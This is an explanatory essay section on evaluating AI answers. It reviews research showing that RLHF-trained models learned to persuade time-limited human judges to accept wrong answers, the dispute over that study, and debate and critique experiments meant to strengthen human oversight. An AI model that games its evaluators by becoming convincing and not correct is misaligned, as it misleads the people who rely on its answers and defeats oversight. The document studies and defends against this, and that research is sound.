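In the reading task, judges had three minutes to work with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they hadn't become careless. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, so the questions were within human ability but beyond what these judges could check in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test a group with more time, so nobody knows how much of the effect would have remained.

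### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge how Wen and colleagues trained the model. They found that the reward model was not given the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. The language model received only the beginning of each passage during training, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by becoming more persuasive.

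They corrected these problems for the version with Arena votes and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reintroduced the problems with missing information but kept the newer model, accuracy improved little, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on several details of the training. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

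Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model that imitates them should have the same limitation. They also defended shortening the passages as common practice among developers with limited computing power.

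The dispute is about how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. Whatever the answer, the judges accepted far more wrong answers from one model than from another that was about equally accurate, and this matters more for evaluation. An evaluator who relied on their approval would have concluded that the more misleading model was better. The judges assessed one model's answer at a time, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better if they had seen both models' answers together.

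### Helping the judge

The simplest way to help judges is to give them the sources behind an answer. But the judges in the reading task had the source and still made mistakes, because they didn't have time to find the relevant part. A critique can direct them to it. Someone who knows no astronomy may accept system B's claim that summer is warm because the Sun is closer. If a critic points out that the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, the judge can look up that fact and reject the claim. A model can write such critiques, though Wen and colleagues note that few tests of this kind of help have used subtle, misleading errors.

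In a debate, two people or models argue for different answers and criticise each other's arguments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using questions about science fiction stories.

1. Two debaters read the story. One had to argue for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one.
2. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.
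3. After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was and chose whether to continue, at a small cost to their score.

Other sessions replaced the debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time with a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of a university debating team. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

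The judges' mistakes suggest how to improve a debate. In 33% of them, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to respond. In 46%, the honest debater, who was defending the right answer, missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

An adviser who is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline to compare with debate. A good question-answering system is right more often, and a judge who simply trusted it might do better than 74%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a review of this research, mentions a stronger baseline in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. Researchers who tried several alternatives to debate found this one the strongest. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from hearing both sides, which is easier to arrange than a full exchange.

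The most recent human test used much stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements in three short turns each, and the participants chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

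| | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Debate helped people abandon false beliefs, but it did not make them reliable judges of the subject. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and the other two changes were not. But the percentages suggest that the debate group had only 92 people and the single-adviser group had 80. With 92 people, a result of 57.6% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, so even after the debate they may have done no better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, which left more room to improve, and its final lead of nine percentage points over the adviser group is within sampling error.

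The benefit was larger when Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Automated judges gained less consistently. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also cite recent work suggesting that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. All these experiments set a true answer against a false one. But when two systems give long answers, both may be partly wrong, or they may share a mistake that neither debater has a reason to mention. An evaluator could deal with this by assigning each answer a separate critic to look for any error in it.

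### When the comparison no longer checks correctness

An expert comparison checks correctness only if the expert can tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one with the time and help available. This depends on working conditions as well as the expert's qualifications. A historian with three minutes may be unable to judge an answer about their own period, while a careful reader with an afternoon and the right documents may be able to.

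An evaluator can test whether experts recognise correct answers by adding pairs in which one answer is known to be correct. Someone who is guessing will usually pick the correct answer in about 40 to 60 out of 100 such pairs, so a score in that range is no evidence that an expert can recognise correct answers. The wrong answers should come from the systems under evaluation, because experts who catch an older model's mistakes may miss a newer model's subtler ones. The experts should also have the same time and sources as in the real evaluation.

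Answers are hardest to judge when nobody knows the correct one yet. The evaluator can sometimes use questions that later evidence will settle, such as what an ongoing experiment will find, and compare the experts' verdicts with the outcome. Otherwise, experts can still check individual steps, but their overall preference shows only which answer they found more convincing.
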